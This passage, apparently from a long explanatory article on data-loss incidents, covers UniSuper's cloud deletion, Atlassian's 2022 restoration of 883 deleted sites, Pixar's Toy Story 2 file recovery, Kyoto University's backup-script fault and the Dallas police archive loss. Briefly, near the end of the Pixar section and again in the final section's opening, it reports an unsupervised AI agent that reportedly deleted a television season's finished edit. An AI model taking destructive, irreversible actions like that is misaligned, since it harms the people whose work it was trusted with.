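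Google wrote that it protects its services with soft deletion, advance notice and human approval, but these safeguards made no difference for UniSuper. The teams needed several days to recover the private cloud, so soft deletion either did not apply when a private cloud's term expired or kept too little to be useful. At Microsoft, engineers could restore the deleted server once the right team was involved.

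UniSuper's recovery took two weeks partly because the fund chose to test each service before opening it, and to let members view their balances before they could make transactions. Paying the wrong person would have been a worse problem than a longer app outage. Neither company published the amount of data or the length of each step, so we don't know how much time these precautions added or how long staff spent copying data.

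Azure DevOps has had a longer outage that did not involve an accidental deletion. In September 2018 the service, then called VSTS, took more than 21 hours to recover in a region of the southern United States because it had to wait for Azure to restore the data centre, according to Microsoft's *Postmortem* (2018). That was twice as long as the recovery in Brazil, where most of what the deleted databases depended on was still intact.

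Ordinary backup tests would not have given UniSuper much warning of this. A test restore like the ones GitLab now runs shows that the data is good, but it uses a working network and working accounts, so it cannot show how long a company would take to recreate them. In June 2024 APRA, the Australian regulator, told banks and pension funds to test whether they could recover both systems and data within the time they can tolerate. APRA's *Security and adequacy of backups* (2024) is about cyber-attacks and does not mention UniSuper, though iTnews took it as a veiled response to the outage in *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls*. Krishnan more specifically advised other companies to rehearse losing their entire cloud provider, which UniSuper had not done.

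## Restoring hundreds of customers into a running service: Atlassian in 2022

On 5 April 2022 a script at Atlassian deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Atlassian had recent backups of all of them. Unlike UniSuper, it also still had its servers, networks and security settings, and more than 99% of its customers went on using them. But restoring the last site took nearly two weeks. Staff had to pick each affected customer's data out of backups that many customers shared, then load it into databases that other customers were still using. They had only done this for a few sites at a time before.

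### The wrong kind of identifier

In 2021 Atlassian built Insight, an app for tracking a company's equipment, into its help-desk product, Jira Service Management. Some sites still had the standalone app, and Atlassian wanted to remove it. One team asked another to do this with an existing script that worked through a list of identifiers.

Each installed app and each site has its own identifier. The team making the request should have supplied the identifiers of the installed apps, but it supplied those of the sites that had the app. The API behind the script accepted either kind and deleted whatever the identifier referred to without warning, so it deleted the whole site when given a site's identifier.

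According to Atlassian, the script went through the usual checks first. A colleague reviewed which part of the API it called and how, but not the list of identifiers. Engineers ran it in staging, where those identifiers did not exist, so the test could not show what they referred to. Then they ran it on 30 live sites, where it removed only the old app because someone had collected the right kind of identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding.

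The trial run tested the script, which worked, but not the list the engineers used next. If they had run the script on the first 30 entries of the new list and waited an hour before continuing, they would have lost 30 sites instead of 883.

The script could perform either a soft deletion or a hard one, which Atlassian sometimes needs for legal reasons. The second mistake was that the engineers ran it in the wrong mode, as Sri Viswanath, then Atlassian's chief technology officer, wrote on 12 April (iTnews, *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*). If they had run a soft deletion, Atlassian could probably have restored the sites much sooner.

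Viswanath called the script faulty. Shane Doerksen, a customer whose site was gone, disagreed in a reply to a forum post by Atlassian's head of engineering, Stephen Deasy (2022), arguing that the script had followed its instructions exactly and that nobody had verified them. In its full review at the end of April, Atlassian cited the API's missing warning and no longer blamed the script. In August Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could delete sites, and in November Atlassian (2022) said it was working on a 14-day delay before a site deletion takes effect.

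### The first morning

Atlassian gives these times for 5 April, in UTC:

- **07:38:** the script starts, and soon deletes its first site.
- **07:46:** a customer opens the first support ticket.
- **08:01:** the script finishes.
- **08:17:** Atlassian starts its process for major incidents.
- **08:53:** staff confirm that the script caused the problem in the ticket.
- **12:38:** Atlassian raises the incident to its highest level of severity, having realised how complicated the restoration will be.

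The script deleted about 38 sites a minute. If it kept a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites when the first ticket arrived and had nearly 600 left to delete. Support staff could hardly have traced one customer's complaint to a maintenance script within minutes. Atlassian's monitoring might have caught the problem sooner, but it raised no alarm because the script used the same process as ordinary deletions.

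According to TechTarget's *IT pros lambaste Atlassian communication amid cloud outage*, Viswanath had at first dated the start of the outage to 20:12 UTC on Monday 4 April, more than 11 hours before the revised time of 07:38 UTC on Tuesday. Atlassian did not explain the change. The revised time fits the first ticket much better. But Cáceres-Brown, a customer who started a long forum thread about the outage, reported having no access since late on Monday, US Eastern time, which would be some hours before the revised start. Cáceres-Brown may just have meant "overnight".

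### From 400 customers to 775

Atlassian knew from the start which sites it had deleted, but took much longer to work out how many customers were affected. It first excluded its own sites, which left about 700. Many of these were inactive, free or very small, so it estimated that the outage affected around 400 customers. TechTarget's *Atlassian cloud outage could take weeks to resolve* reports that estimate, which Atlassian gave to the press along with a share of 0.18% of all its customers.

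For the review, Atlassian used its official definition of a customer and counted 775. Most of the affected users belonged to the original 400, so the correction added many organisations but only a minority of the users. The early count of 700 sites was probably also too low, because each site belongs to one customer and 775 customers must have at least 775 sites.

Nobody outside Atlassian knows how many people lost access. In the podcast episode *The April 2022 Atlassian Outage*, the reliability engineers Jones and Murphy complained that "775 customers" could mean almost any number of users. Atlassian's progress reports gave the percentage of affected users whose access it had restored, but never the total.

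### Why good backups were not enough

Atlassian kept its backups for 30 days, tested them regularly, and could restore any single database to an earlier point in time. It also had replicas in other data centres that could take over within about two minutes, but these would have copied the deletions.

Restoring the data was difficult because it had to go back into databases that other customers were still using. Atlassian keeps many customers' data in the same databases, an arrangement called multi-tenancy. Suppose one database holds data for 1,000 customers and the script deleted the data of four. Restoring the whole database to just before the deletion would bring back the four, but it would also erase everything the other 996 had done since. After three days, that would be a far larger loss than the first one. Staff therefore have to add the four customers back while the database keeps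 running.

AWS's *Managed database backup and recovery in a multi-tenant SaaS application* describes how to do this:

1. Restore the entire backup, with every customer in it, to a temporary database.
2. Go through the tables one by one and copy out the rows that carry the lost customer's identifier.
3. Load those rows into the live database.
4. Delete the temporary database, which can be expensive to keep.

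Restoring only some customers into a running service is harder the more the customers share. If each customer has a separate database, staff can restore it and connect the application to the restored copy. If all customers share the same tables, staff have to separate their data row by row. A company can instead export each customer's data separately at every backup, so that it is already separated when it needs restoring. But this may not be practical with many customers, and Atlassian had more than 200,000.

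Grouping customers by database for restoration would save work, because one temporary database can supply the rows of every lost customer in it. Atlassian has not said whether it did this. Deasy wrote that the company grouped customers by the size and complexity of their sites, the edition they paid for, how long they had been customers, and several other factors.

A site's data was also spread across many services, each with its own storage. One held its settings, another its users and their permissions, and others its attachments, its Jira issues or its pages in Confluence, Atlassian's product for shared documents. The restored pieces had to match, because a Jira issue that came back without its permissions might be readable by the wrong people or by nobody.

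Atlassian had prepared for smaller and larger disasters than this one. It regularly restored data for single customers, or a few at once, who had deleted their own. It could also restore all its customers to a new environment, which would have been simpler in one way, because a new environment contains nobody's current work. But it had not automated restores of any size in between, and it had no written procedure that staff could quickly automate for several hundred sites.

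### The first method: new sites with new identifiers

The engineers began with the procedure they had used for single sites. One group carried it out by hand for a few customers to confirm the steps were right, while another wrote programs to run the same steps on larger batches. Atlassian called this approach Restoration 1.

For each deleted site, staff created a new one with the right licences and products, and moved it to the correct region. They then restored its settings, users and permissions, main databases, attachments, data held by other services, and finally third-party apps. Atlassian checked the result, and then the customer did. Staff had to do most of the roughly 70 steps in order.

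Much of this work was needed because the new site had new identifiers. Atlassian's systems treat a site's identifier as permanent, so many of them store it in their own records. For example, if site 90 replaced site 17, the restored records still pointed to site 17, which no longer existed. Staff had to find those references in every service and change them to 90.

Third-party apps made the restoration harder because outside companies run them and keep their own records of each site. Atlassian had to coordinate with every app's maker for every site, and it opened tickets for each of its partner companies to keep them informed. Even so, its support staff warned one customer that the apps might not work at first and that Atlassian could not guarantee their data.

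The procedure is tedious but manageable for one site, which is probably why nobody had replaced it before. After the engineers improved it, restoring a batch took about 48 hours. Atlassian also stopped all other changes to its software on 8 April, partly to keep updates from introducing inconsistencies into customers' data.

### The second method: the old identifiers again

On 9 April, when the first method was projected to take three weeks, Atlassian's engineers proposed another. They would re-create the deleted records in each system under their original identifiers instead of creating new sites. They would begin with the site's entry in an internal system called the Catalogue Service. Everything that referred to the site would then be correct without any changes.

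This approach, Restoration 2, had just over 30 steps. Staff no longer had to translate identifiers or consult each app's maker about each site. The remaining steps depended less on one another, so many could run at the same time. Engineers could also start the slowest jobs, such as restoring large databases and synchronising user accounts, early enough to finish them before the steps that depended on them.

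To switch methods, the engineers had to rewrite much of the automation they had just built and test the new method from the beginning, repeating checks they had already done for the old one. Meanwhile, other staff kept restoring sites with the old method, and the coordinators had to keep track of both. The new method did not go into full use until 14 April.

It was still clearly worth it, because after nine days the first method had restored only 112 of the 883 sites.

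| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | Over 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time needed | About 48 hours a batch | About 12 hours a site |
| Period of use | 5–14 April | 14–17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |
| Sites per day | About 12 | About 250 |
| Share of affected users per day | About 6% | About 15% |

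The last two rows are calculated from Atlassian's figures, counting nine days for the first method and three for the second. The nine days include those before the first method had restored any sites. Over the six days from the first successful restorations on 8 April, it restored about 19 sites a day.

### How much faster the second method was

The second method was about 20 times as fast as the first when measured by sites, but less than three times as fast when measured by users. Sites restored by the first method had nearly eight times as many users on average, and large sites take longer to restore because they have bigger databases and more accounts. Some of the improvement in sites per day therefore came from the sites being smaller. The comparison by users accounts for this difference, but it may understate the second method's improvement, since a small site needed many of the same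 steps as a large one.

This also helps to explain the three-week projection. At 12 sites a day, the first method would have needed more than ten weeks to restore all 883, and finishing in three weeks would have required an average of 42 a day. The projection looks more realistic when progress is measured in users. Atlassian's status log, *Multiple sites showing down/under maintenance* (2022), records 35% of affected users as restored on 11 April and 53% on the evening of 14 April, or about 5% a day. At that rate, the rest would have been back around 24 April, 19 days after the deletion.

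The engineers also had reason to expect to restore more sites per day. They were restoring up to 60 sites in a batch, and by 12 April they could run several batches at once. Two full batches every 48 hours would average 60 sites a day and restore all 883 in about 15 days. Three weeks was therefore a reasonable guess, though Atlassian did not publish the calculation behind it.

If the three weeks ran from the day of the deletion, the second method saved about eight days. It might have saved more if the engineers had chosen it at once, since five days of preparation and three of restoring would have ended on about 13 April. But they would have had to prepare it without the experience they gained from the first method, and the largest customers might have waited longer.

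Customers could see little of this. On 7 April Atlassian said that full recovery could take days, and on 11 April it said up to two more weeks. Doerksen calculated from the status page that Atlassian was restoring 4% to 5% of users a day, and warned the others in Cáceres-Brown's thread that some of them might wait almost two weeks longer. The calculation was correct, but the pace increased soon afterwards. The log shows restoration at 62% on the evening of 15 April, when Atlassian had just doubled the size of its batches, and at 99% early on 17 April. That evening Atlassian announced that it had restored everyone, and it closed the incident late on 18 April.

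### Customers who could not report the outage

The script had also deleted each site's web address and its administrators' contact details from Atlassian's live systems. Atlassian's support form asks customers to log in and rejects technical requests without a valid site address, so most of the affected customers could not use it to report that their site was missing. Atlassian eventually told them to file the request as a billing question, which did not need an address, and said staff would pass it on.

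Some customers also lost the tools they used to handle their own outages. The deleted products included Opsgenie, which alerts a company's engineers when something breaks, and Statuspage, which companies use to tell their customers about it.

Atlassian had trouble reaching customers too. It wrote to the billing and technical contacts it still had on file, but many were out of date. Staff rebuilt the list from billing systems, old support tickets, backups and direct approaches to customers. Atlassian opened a ticket for each customer, but the support system used the deleted identifiers to sort tickets by priority. The new tickets therefore did not show up in the right queues, and Atlassian spent several days building replacements. On 13 April, eight days after the deletion, Deasy wrote that some customers had still not heard from the company.

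Atlassian posted on its status page within 90 minutes of the start of the incident, but the updates were vague and often repeated word for word. It sent its first general message on Twitter on 7 April and did not publish a detailed explanation until 12 April. Jaime Vogel, chief information officer of the roadside assistance company RAC WA, wrote that business there "grinds to a halt" without Atlassian's services (Information Age, 2022). Vogel sympathised with the engineers but criticised the lack of communication. Scott Farquhar, then one of Atlassian's two chief executives, agreed on the forum that the company should have been more open earlier. He said that many executives had been at its annual conference and that COVID had kept much of the communications team away.

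Murphy would have put better communication first among Atlassian's planned improvements, better incident handling second, and the technical changes last. But the missing contacts were also a technical problem. The customer had to check a restored site as the last step, so Atlassian could not finish restoring it until it had found someone to do that.

### Checking and handing back the sites

As the engineers restored data faster, checking the restored sites became the bottleneck. Atlassian brought in more than 450 support engineers, working in shifts around the clock, to test the sites by hand. By 14 April it had automated part of the testing and halved the time needed. It tracked each site's progress in a dedicated Jira project so engineering and support staff could see which steps remained.

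On 12 April Viswanath estimated that each customer's restoration would take four to five days from start to finish, compared with about 48 hours to restore a batch. Customers could therefore wait for days after their restoration had officially begun. Doerksen was still waiting 51 hours after Atlassian said it was starting on the site.

Customers could choose to admit all their users at once or start with a few testers. Atlassian kept email off on restored sites until customers had checked them. Customers might also have to approve changes to user groups, because people could have joined or left the company during the outage.

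Customers had also kept working during the outage. One had gone back to Outlook and marked emails with a colour for each employee. Another, whose site came back over the Easter weekend, planned to spend Monday morning entering the tickets that staff had tracked by hand. This extra work adds to the harm done by a long recovery, though it doesn't count as lost data.

### Five minutes of lost work, and 57 exceptions

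For most customers, Atlassian restored the main databases to a point five minutes before their sites were deleted. It could have restored some databases to a later point, but it wanted the same point for all of them. Otherwise, a Confluence page might refer to a file uploaded after the restored copy of the file storage ended. Staff restored the other systems to the same point or brought them up to date by replaying recorded events.

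For some of the early restorations, staff picked backups by hand, without a common rule about which to use. As a result, 57 customers got back Confluence or Insight databases from more than five minutes before the deletion. Atlassian found this in an audit after the restorations and recovered the missing data. But staff could not simply replace the older databases, because the customers already had their sites back and could have changed them since. When Atlassian published its review at the end of April, it was still helping these customers add the missing changes.

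Atlassian wrote in the same review that no customer had lost more than five minutes of data. For the 57, that depended on finishing these repairs. Atlassian also said it had met its target of losing no more than an hour of data but had missed its target for recovery time. The first customers waited about three days in 2022, and Atlassian now aims to restore normal service within six hours.

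## Checking that restored files are right: Toy Story 2

In 1998 someone at the animation studio Pixar accidentally deleted most of the files for *Toy Story 2*, which was still in production. Pixar restored them within two days, tested them and called its crew back to work. The crew had been building on the restored files for about a week when Pixar discovered that the files were incomplete.

Most of what is publicly known about the recovery comes from Oren Jacob, then an associate technical director on the film. He described it in a Quora answer, *How Toy Story 2 Was Deleted*, and in an interview used in The Next Web's *How Pixar’s Toy Story 2 was deleted twice* (2012). Jacob was recalling events from about 14 years earlier and called his memory foggy. The two accounts mostly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from him. Pixar does not appear to have published a technical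 report like GitLab's or Atlassian's.

### Forty files, then four

Jacob was in the office of a colleague, Larry Cutler, looking at the directory that held the files for Woody, the film's cowboy hero. It had about 40 files. When Cutler looked again, it had four. Then the directory was gone. In the parent directory, they saw directories for three other characters, then one, then nothing.

Someone had probably run the Unix command `rm -r -f *` at the top of the project. `rm` removes files, `-r` extends the removal to every directory inside the current one, `-f` skips confirmation, and the asterisk stands for everything in the current directory. Maxwell writes in *A Coding Mishap Nearly Wiped Out A Beloved Pixar Masterpiece*, a summary of interviews in the Wall Street Journal, that technical staff routinely used this command to free up space in their personal directories. Pixar never found out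 who had typed it. A 2026 TechSpot article quotes Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull as saying that the person may not even have known.

Jacob phoned the machine room and told the staff to unplug the server. Cutting the power can damage files that a computer is writing, but an orderly shutdown would have given the command more time to run. The crew's machines kept working for a few minutes, then froze when they needed something from the server. When staff restarted the server a few hours later, the project was a tenth of its proper size.

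About 400 people used Pixar's network. Roughly 150 of them were working on *Toy Story 2*, and most of the others were finishing *A Bug's Life*. Nearly everyone on *Toy Story 2* could write to nearly all of its files. They needed this access because each shot combines models, animation and lighting that different people make and keep changing. Administrators could have limited each person to the files they needed, but would have had to adjust the permissions constantly. On Unix, anyone who can add files to a directory can normally also remove files from it, so nearly everyone on the crew could delete the film.

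### An empty error log

After the deletion, Pixar's leaders at first expected to restore the film that night and lose half a day's work, according to Catmull in *The Toy Story 2 Disaster*, an excerpt from the book *Creativity, Inc.* (2014). Pixar had earlier lost most of the ants in *A Bug's Life* and restored them without trouble.

Pixar kept its backups on tape and did not regularly test them. The film's data came to about 10 gigabytes, but the backup system had a maximum file size of 4 gigabytes. The Next Web reports that the backups reached this limit and that new data then pushed out older files. The backup program should have logged an error, but its log was on the full volume and stayed at zero bytes. The error log would also be empty after a successful backup, so an administrator could not tell from it that anything had gone wrong.

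This explanation is a little muddled. A limit on file size and a full disk are different faults, and it isn't obvious why either would remove older files. Jacob's written account mentions only a full disk that hid the errors. Either way, the tapes held only part of the film, and nobody had a record of which part.

It is also unclear how long the backups had been failing. Techdirt's *How Toy Story 2 Almost Got Deleted* says they had not worked for a month. Jacob's team was later willing to rely only on a full backup from about two months earlier, and thought only that it might work.

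### The restore that passed its test

Restoring from the tapes took no more than 48 hours. To test the restored files, staff rendered about 2,000 frames, one from each shot (the stretch of film between two cuts). Rendering calculates a picture from the files that describe the characters, sets, movement and lights. This was a reasonable test because a frame should not come out right if a model or texture in it is missing.

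The restored pictures looked good. The team seems to have noticed only about ten missing shots, which it attributed to losing the latest week's work. Pixar invited the crew back.

Over the next several days, some shots produced "attach" errors. An attach is the point where an object passes from one part of a character to another, as when Woody takes off his hat and it stops following his head and starts following his hand. Some people also found that their shots had gone back to much earlier versions, so someone who had been working on version 420 might now find version 20. The team compared shots and realised that the restore was incomplete.

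Jacob told The Next Web that he could not explain why the test frames had come out so well, but the two accounts suggest several likely reasons.

- **One frame is a small part of a shot.** A film of about 90 minutes has around 130,000 frames, so 2,000 is about 1.5% of them. If Woody's hat comes off halfway through a shot, a frame from the beginning shows it safely on his head.
- **Old files render too.** Version 20 of a shot can produce a perfectly clean picture. Only someone who remembered version 420 would know that it was the wrong one.
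- **Rendering uses only the files it needs.** If a file was missing but none of the 2,000 frames needed it, the test gave no sign of this.
- **The checking software was poor.** Staff had written it in a hurry, and it failed to report several important kinds of error. They also had no clean copy of the project to compare with the restored one.

The lack of a clean copy was probably the most serious problem. Staff had no list of the files that should have been there, which even a simple program could have used to find the missing ones. They could only check whether the restored files worked, and most of them did.

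Jacob said the work done after the false recovery was wasted because the restored files were unreliable. If all 150 people on the film worked on those files for five days, that was 750 person-days of labour. The false recovery also left the team less sure of what to trust. Jacob told The Next Web that if 10% of the show was not on the tape, nobody knew which 10%.

### The workstation at Susman's house

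Pixar sent the crew home again, and about 30 senior staff met to discuss what to do. The only option seemed to be the two-month-old backup. Then Galyn Susman, the supervising technical director, remembered that she had a copy of the project on her workstation at home, where she had been working since her son was born.

The accounts disagree about how Susman kept the copy up to date. The Next Web says her computer received changes over an ISDN line, an early digital phone connection. Catmull says it copied the whole project automatically once a week, while Maxwell says Susman took the computer to the office every week. Jacob thought the copy was about two weeks old when they fetched it. That would fit a weekly update, because the copy could have been up to a week old at the time of the deletion, and more than a week passed before they fetched it.

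If the updates were automatic, an update that week, after the faulty restore, could have replaced Susman's good files with older ones. None of the accounts mentions this risk, so perhaps the updates had stopped, or the risk only seems obvious in hindsight.

Susman and Jacob drove to the house, wrapped the computer in blankets, strapped it into the back seat and drove slowly back to Pixar. Staff there most feared that the disk would fail when they started the computer. It started, and they copied everything off the disk before doing anything else.

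### Merging three partial copies

Before resuming work, staff compared Susman's copy with the two-month-old backup and found so many inconsistencies that they could not tell which was better. They decided to assemble a new set of files, choosing the best version of each one.

They also assembled a third source from stray files around the building. It included files left behind by failed renders, backup directories on animators' machines, and the latest entries from some of the surviving version histories. To find more, staff searched the network for names ending in .old, .sav or .bak, which people and programs often give to spare copies.

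A comparison of the backup with Susman's copy decided what happened to each file:

| Result of the comparison | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The file was the same in both | Accept it | Two separately made copies agreed |
| Only Susman's copy had it | Accept it | Someone had probably created it since the backup |
| Only the backup had it | Check by hand | Crews rarely delete production files, so its absence was suspicious |
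| The two versions differed | Check by hand | Either could be the right one |
| Someone had changed it since Susman's copy | Check by hand | It could be newer work or a product of the faulty restore |

Jacob explained the decisions about files that only one copy had. The other reasons in the table are inferences.

The rules for accepting files look sound. A file that was the same in both copies had probably not changed for about six weeks, and a tape and a home computer were unlikely to have damaged it in exactly the same way. The file could still be out of date if someone had changed it in the last two weeks, but staff might have caught that if a newer version turned up elsewhere. A file found only in Susman's copy could have been new or missed by the tape, but the right decision was the same in either case.

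These rules settled about 70,000 files and left 30,000 to check. Jacob rounded the total down to 100,000 from a number "well into the six figures" to make the arithmetic easier, so the real counts may have been higher.

About a dozen people checked the remaining files from Friday to Monday morning, sleeping in shifts. Each person received a printed list of 500 files to check in eight hours. They compared the available versions of each file in xdiff, a program that displays files side by side and marks the differences, and chose one. Within a couple of hours, colleagues had written scripts that opened 20 comparisons at once.

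These figures are consistent. At 500 files per eight hours, 30,000 files would take 480 hours of work, or 40 hours each for 12 people, which is just about possible in a weekend. At that rate, each file got about a minute. In a minute, someone who knows the production can see that one version is shorter, older or cut off in the middle, but can hardly judge whether every number in a lighting file is right.

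Sorting the files by rule first made the job manageable, because people then had to look only at files there was some reason to doubt. At the same pace, checking all 100,000 by eye would have taken each of the 12 people about 17 eight-hour days.

### What Pixar got back

Pixar then ran a test render of every shot. Only a dozen or so failed, and the crew fixed those and went back to work. Judging by Jacob's accounts, which give no dates, the recovery took nearly two weeks.

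The crew never recovered several per cent of the files, which would be several thousand files. Many version histories were also lost, so the crew could not return to earlier versions of those files. Jacob did not know how the film could still render. Perhaps many of the missing files were old experiments and abandoned versions that no shot used any more, since a production directory that 150 people write to is likely to contain many of them.

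Some shots may also have rendered with mistakes that nobody noticed. The final test was much like the one the faulty restore had passed. Its result was more reliable the second time because people had already compared the files with other copies, but the test could still have missed an old version of a shot or an error in the middle of one.

The usual account of *Toy Story 2* is simpler. In Catmull's excerpt, the backups fail, Susman remembers the computer, and its files restore Woody and the rest of the movie. The excerpt leaves out the false recovery and the weekend spent comparing files. TechSpot describes the days of checking, but it also says Susman's machine probably held the only intact version of the film.

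Nobody at Pixar could establish that her copy was intact. It was the best of three incomplete sources, and staff used the tape backup, which most versions of the story dismiss, to help decide which files in her copy to trust. Her copy also did not contain a finished film. Techdirt noted in 2012 that the deletion had hit the master copies of the characters, sets and animation, rather than the movie itself.

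Audiences never saw most of the recovered work. In December 1998 Pixar's leading filmmakers decided the film was not good enough and rewrote it over the winter break. The crew remade it in about nine months for release in November 1999. According to The Next Web, they kept the main characters, Andy's room and one sequence in a toy shop, and threw out nearly all the animation, camera work and lighting.

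The recovery was still worthwhile. Nobody knew during that weekend that Pixar would start again, and Catmull estimated that reassembling the lost film would have taken 30 people a year. The crew also kept the characters, among other things. But they stopped using most of the merged files within months, so it is impossible to know how good those files were. Pixar at least chose to start again. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the makers of a television season who did not have that choice, because an AI agent reportedly wiped their finished edit.

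### What to check before people go back to work

Pixar first tested whether the restored files worked, but it would have done better to start by checking whether any were missing. The steps below begin with the checking tools, because a faulty tool makes every later result unreliable, and end with the slowest tests.

1. **Check that the tools can report a failure.** Make sure that the restore program has written a log, and that the log is on a disk with free space. Then take a small copy of the data, remove one file, replace another with an older version and cut a third short. If the checking program reports no errors, fix it before using it on the real data.
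2. **Count what came back.** Compare the number of files and their total size with figures from before the deletion, then compare the full list of names. If nobody kept such a list, an older backup or a colleague's copy can serve as a rough one. Pixar had already measured the project's size to find out how much it had lost, and the same command would have been worth running again after the restore.
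3. **Check how recent the files are.** Look at the newest date in each part of the data, because one part may come from an older backup than the rest, as happened with Atlassian's 57 wrongly dated restores. Ask a few people which version they were working on when the deletion happened. At Pixar, one animator with a good memory might have exposed the problem in minutes.
4. **Compare the contents.** A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the contents do. If there are checksums from before the deletion, compare them with new ones. Otherwise, compare the files with another copy, accept those that agree and have people look at the rest.
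5. **Follow the links between files.** A shot refers to models, and the models refer to textures. A program can go through these references and report any that lead to a missing file or to the wrong version.
6. **Use the data as its owners do.** Render some whole shots as well as single frames, and choose the ones most likely to break, such as those in which Woody takes off his hat. Random samples are useful too, but they tend to miss rare problems.
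7. **Let a few people in first.** Ask them to do a day's normal work and report anything odd. Keep their new files separate from the restored ones, and keep every source copy unchanged, so that a mistake at this stage costs a day for a few people instead of a week for the whole crew.

The first three checks need little more than a few commands and some questions, and would probably have caught Pixar's problem on the first day. Comparing contents can take much longer, and a team with a large database may have to reopen it before the comparison is finished. In that case, the team should tell users which parts it hasn't checked yet, so they can watch for mistakes in their own work.

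## When no copy survives: Kyoto University, the Dallas police and a Swedish television season

Pixar could merge three incomplete copies of its film, but some owners have had nothing to merge. In 2021 Kyoto University had no backup of four research groups' deleted files, and the city of Dallas permanently lost more than 20 terabytes of archived police files. In October 2026 a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a television season. Owners in this position can recreate the data, look for scattered duplicates, or do without it.

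### A script that changed while it was running

On 16 December 2021, Kyoto University warned users of its supercomputer that a fault in its backup program had deleted perhaps nearly 100 terabytes of files from /LARGE0, one of several large disk systems where researchers keep their files. The university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) gives corrected figures of about 77 terabytes and 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups. The university could not restore the files of four of those groups from backup.

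The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), explained the fault in a letter of apology, which the technology news site The Stack translated. The backup script included a command to delete log files more than 10 days old. HPE improved the script and, to make it easier to read, renamed the variable that set the location for this command. It then overwrote the old version with the new one while the old one was still running.

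Bash, the program that runs such scripts, does not load the whole script at the start. It reads the file piece by piece, so if someone replaces the text partway through, bash carries on with the new text. In simplified form, with invented names, this is what happened:

```
OLD VERSION
1  old_name = "logs"
2  copy files to the backup disks
3  delete files older than 10 days in /LARGE0/ + old_name

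NEW VERSION
1  new_name = "logs"
2  copy files to the backup disks
3  delete files older than 10 days in /LARGE0/ + new_name

WHAT RAN
1  old_name = "logs"                   (old version)
2  copy files to the backup disks      (HPE replaces the script)
3  delete files older than 10 days in /LARGE0/ + new_name

(new version; new_name is blank)
```

Line 3 should have searched only the log folder. But line 1 of the new version never ran, so `new_name` had no value, and the command searched all of /LARGE0. The pseudocode assumes that the script joined the variable to the name of the disk system. If the script used the variable alone, the command would have received no directory and would probably have searched the script's working directory.

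Both versions of this simplified script work when run from start to finish, so an ordinary test of the new one would have found nothing wrong. HPE could have waited for the old script to end. It could also have saved the new version as a separate file and then swapped the names, because a running program keeps reading the file it opened. Bash can also stop a script at an undefined variable, but that setting is off by default.

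The age limit in the command still worked. The deletion began at 17:32 on 14 December and removed only files that nobody had updated since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly 11 days earlier. This fits the way `find`, the program HPE used, rounds a file's age down to whole days, so "more than 10 days" means at least 11.

Researchers therefore kept their most recently changed files and lost older ones. People take longer to notice that an older file is missing, which may be why the deletion went on for 43 hours, until 12:43 on 16 December. At a steady pace, the script would have deleted nearly 800,000 files an hour, and stopping it after four hours would have saved more than 90% of the lost files.

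### Ten groups with a backup and four without

The deleted files had not changed for at least 11 days, so even a week-old backup would have held their latest versions. But according to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the university backed up /LARGE0 by periodically synchronising it with a second disk system, and each synchronisation removed from the copy any file that had disappeared from the original. If a group's files were synchronised after the deletion reached them, their backup copies would have been deleted too.

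The university has not explained why four groups had no copies to restore. Their copies may have disappeared in this way, or the groups may not have had backups switched on, since users could change their backup settings. The university stopped the backup program when it discovered the problem, which may have saved the copies that the other ten groups needed.

Stopping the backup program also left everyone without new backups for more than six weeks. The university began resuming them on 31 January 2022, after replacing the faulty part of the program with a method that does not delete anything. Deleted files now stay in the backup for about a week. That would have been long enough to recover from the December deletion, but not from one that went unnoticed for two weeks. The university also advised users to keep their own copies of important files on another system.

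HPE took full responsibility, according to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*. Neither HPE nor the university described what the four groups' files contained, which makes it hard to judge the damage. A group could rerun a simulation whose results were lost if it still had the program and its input, but it could not replace measurements of something that had since changed.

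### Dallas moves the placeholders and deletes the files

The city of Dallas moved police files from cloud storage back to its own servers in early 2021 because the cloud charges kept rising. The city council commissioned the law firm Kirkland & Ellis to investigate what went wrong, and the firm's *Report to the City of Dallas March 2021 Data Loss Incident* (2022) is the fullest account.

Dallas used Commvault software to archive old files. When nobody had opened a file for a set period, the software moved it to cheaper storage and left a small placeholder, called a stub, in its place. The period was 18 months for most of the K Drive, the police department's shared drive, nine months for the family violence cases on that drive, and 10 months for FUSION, a server that held data copied from mobile phones. Opening a stub fetched the file from the archive. Most of the people the investigators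 interviewed had not known that the city archived anything.

Before moving a server like this, staff need to replace the stubs with the archived files. A backup technician tried to do this, but it failed for some servers, and millions of stubs went to City Hall without their files. The city then waited 30 days to see if users would report a problem, and nobody did.

The 30-day wait was a weaker test than it seemed because most of the archive was still in the cloud and the stubs still pointed to it. A detective who opened a stub during that time would probably have received the file as usual. The missing files would become noticeable only after someone deleted the archive.

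On 30 and 31 March the technician removed 17 old servers and five storage policies from Commvault, and the software deleted their archives. Commvault had warned that data would be lost, and deleting a storage policy required the user to type "erase and reuse media". The technician went ahead because he thought the warnings concerned old copies that the city no longer needed. He already intended to delete data, so the warnings did not correct his mistaken belief that another copy existed.

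Police officers began reporting files they could not open on Monday 5 April, and the technician stopped the deletions that morning. By evening Commvault's support staff had found the cause. There were three places where a copy might have survived, and none of them had one:

- The city had kept a second storage site in Arizona, but the technician had deleted it in January. "Delete Arizona library" was the first item in the migration plan.
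- Azure, which provided the cloud storage, offered soft deletion. It had not done so when Dallas first became a customer, and nobody had switched it on since.
- The disks themselves were no help, because Commvault stored identical pieces of data only once, with an index of which pieces made up which file. Without the index, nobody could put the files back together.

### Why the figures for Dallas differ

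| Account | Deleted | Recovered | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's first figures, 2021 (KERA News) | 22 TB | 14.49 TB | 7.51 TB |
| City's report, 30 September 2021 (CBS News) | Not given | Not given | 20.9 TB |
| Investigation, February 2022 (Kirkland & Ellis) | 23.94 TB | 3.26 TB | 20.68 TB |

The first row comes from KERA News' *City Of Dallas Says Cost Control, Mismanagement Contributed To Police Data Loss* (2021), and the second from CBS News' *City Of Dallas Releases Report On Nearly 21 Terabytes Of Lost Data*.

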